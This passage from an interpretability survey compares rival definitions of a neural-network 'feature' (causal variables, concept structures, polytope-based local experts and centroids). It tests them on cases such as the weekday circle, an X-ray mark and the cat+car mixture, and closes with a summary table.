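where the matrix A rotates the previous word's vector to keep the two apart. If toxic content has the direction v, it now also appears along Av when the *previous* word was toxic. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies "echo" vectors. The two directions stand for the same concept, but they may affect the next word differently. A researcher could detect toxic text well with one of them and still fail to make the output less toxic by removing it. It is unclear whether this is one useful unit or two.

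### Variables that change the output

Causal accounts replace usefulness with a test. Walker and colleagues describe an earlier definition of this kind, by Park and others, in which a feature is a variable that the context sets and that leads to a particular output. Joshi and colleagues supply a notation for such tests, although they use "feature" for any subspace of a layer and treat its meaning as a separate question. Let z be a quantity in the network, and let do(z := a) mean setting z to a and letting the rest of the computation run. A causal definition could then say that z is a feature with respect to some behaviour y if

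p(y | do(z := a)) ≠ p(y | do(z := b))

for at least two values a and b.

This definition is the best one for an auditor with one trained model. The X-ray mark is a feature of the small networks if editing it changes their diagnoses, and the neuron for false answers is a feature whether or not any other network has it. The test also gives a more detailed result for the weekdays. Moving from one day to another changes the model's answer, so the day is a feature, but moving part of the way doesn't change the hour, so the time of day isn't part of that feature.

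The result can depend on where researchers intervene. Gupta and colleagues found abrupt changes between days when they edited layer 2 of Llama, but smoother ones when they edited layer 28, close to the output. They think late edits affect the next-word scores fairly directly, while the layers after an early edit can amplify or suppress it. A researcher who tested only layer 28 might have concluded that the positions between days were meaningful.

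Causal tests don't distinguish cat from cat+car either. If later layers use both cat and car, pushing the activations along the sum of the two directions changes the output, so the sum passes the test too. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about methods that learn features from changes in the data. If the changes always affect sentiment and topic together, the method can't recover them separately. They also warn against reading too much into a successful edit. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse more requests, that doesn't establish that the edit found *the* mechanism for refusal or that it will work on new kinds of prompts.

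### Human concepts

Barez and colleagues add a concept to the causal test by defining a feature associated with a concept c as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts c and is causally relevant to it. The structure can be a direction or a curved surface, so the weekday circle qualifies. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept, but the word "bank" is not, because it can also refer to the side of a river.

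Whether a network's private properties count as features depends on whose concepts count, and the survey is inconsistent about that. If people must be able to interpret c, the X-ray mark is a feature but a strange intermediate quantity in one network may not be, which is the same problem AlphaFold raises. If concepts can be specific to machines, the quantity can qualify, but then somebody has to decide what makes it one distinct unit.

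This definition is useful in practice because naming a feature's concept gives researchers a prediction to test. But it doesn't pick out one structure per concept. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures for refusal. Cat+car also qualifies as a feature for "cat", because it predicts cats to some extent and editing it affects how the model handles cats.

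### Local experts

The last rival definition is based on regions of inputs rather than on activations. Each ReLU in a network is either on or off, and inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off form a region. Within a region, the network applies one fixed formula, multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposed describing networks by these regions because directions alone can mislead. It reports that InceptionV1 classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when the activations for the picture were increased without changing their direction.

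Walker and colleagues call the formula for each region a *local expert* and summarise it by a vector, the *centroid*. Each entry of the centroid is the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes as one input increases. In symbols, the centroid is Jᵀ1, where J is the matrix of these rates for the individual outputs and 1 is a vector of ones. For example, a layer might have the outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ − 1). For the input (2, 0), only the first neuron is on, and the centroid is (1, 0). The centroid is the same for (4, 0), although the first neuron's activation has doubled. For (2, 3), both neurons are on and the centroid is (1, 1).

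One hypothesis is that features are directions in the space of centroids. Under it, a characteristic of the input counts as a feature only if the network represents it and it influences the output. In the clothing experiment, a classifier could recover colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour helped with the task, but could recover it from the activations regardless. The X-ray example needs this distinction between what a network represents and what it uses, and the distinction applies to a single network.

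In a comparison of dictionaries for two generations of a vision model, DINOv2 and DINOv3, many entries trained on DINOv2's activations had a closest match in DINOv3 with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Entries trained on centroids matched much better. If that holds up, centroids might be better than activations for finding features that recur across models. But two models are too few to tell, and they may differ in more than size.

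However, centroids are an imperfect measure of influence because they add up the outputs. Suppose one local expert gives a picture a score of x for "coat" and −x for "shirt", and another gives it −x and x. Their answers are opposite whenever x isn't zero, but both have a centroid of zero. Conversely, adding the same quantity to every score never changes the classifier's answer, but it changes the centroids if the quantity depends on the input. The hypothesis also concerns single directions, so it has the same difficulty with circles as the original limit definition, and it has no rule for preferring cat to cat+car.

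### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies each definition to the hard cases and to the mixture cat+car. "Mark" refers to the X-ray mark in a small network that relies on it, and "private property" refers to a property that affects one network's behaviour and appears in no other network.

| Definition | Curves in InceptionV1 | Weekday circle | Mark | Private property | cat+car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
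| Limit definition | depends on how larger networks tile | no, but single days may be | no | no | no, unless large networks keep it |
| Engels and colleagues: irreducible part | ten features | yes if continuous, no if seven exact points | yes | yes | yes |
| Wattenberg and Viégas: useful unit | yes, but the number is unclear | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Causal variable | yes, if edits change the output | yes for the days, no for the time between them | yes | yes | yes |
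| Barez and colleagues: structure for a concept | yes | yes | yes | only if machine concepts count | yes, for both cat and car |
| Walker and colleagues: direction among centroids | untested | no, but single days may be | yes | yes | yes, if it influences the output |

The limit definition does worst on the two columns that matter most for auditing a particular model, because it turns a question about that model into one about other models. It does best on the last column, where most of the rivals include cat+car or don't settle whether it is a feature. Bereska and Gavves's version excludes cat+car only if somebody already knows the parts.

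Combining definitions would help with some of these cases. One could require that sufficiently large networks reliably dedicate an irreducible *subspace* to a property. This would cover a continuous circle and still exclude cat+car if larger networks separate the two. One could then use causal tests to check which of these features a given model relies on. But this combination would still leave out the mark and the private property, since neither recurs in large networks. An auditor would therefore have to run the causal tests on everything in the model that might affect its behaviour, including units that fail the limit definition.
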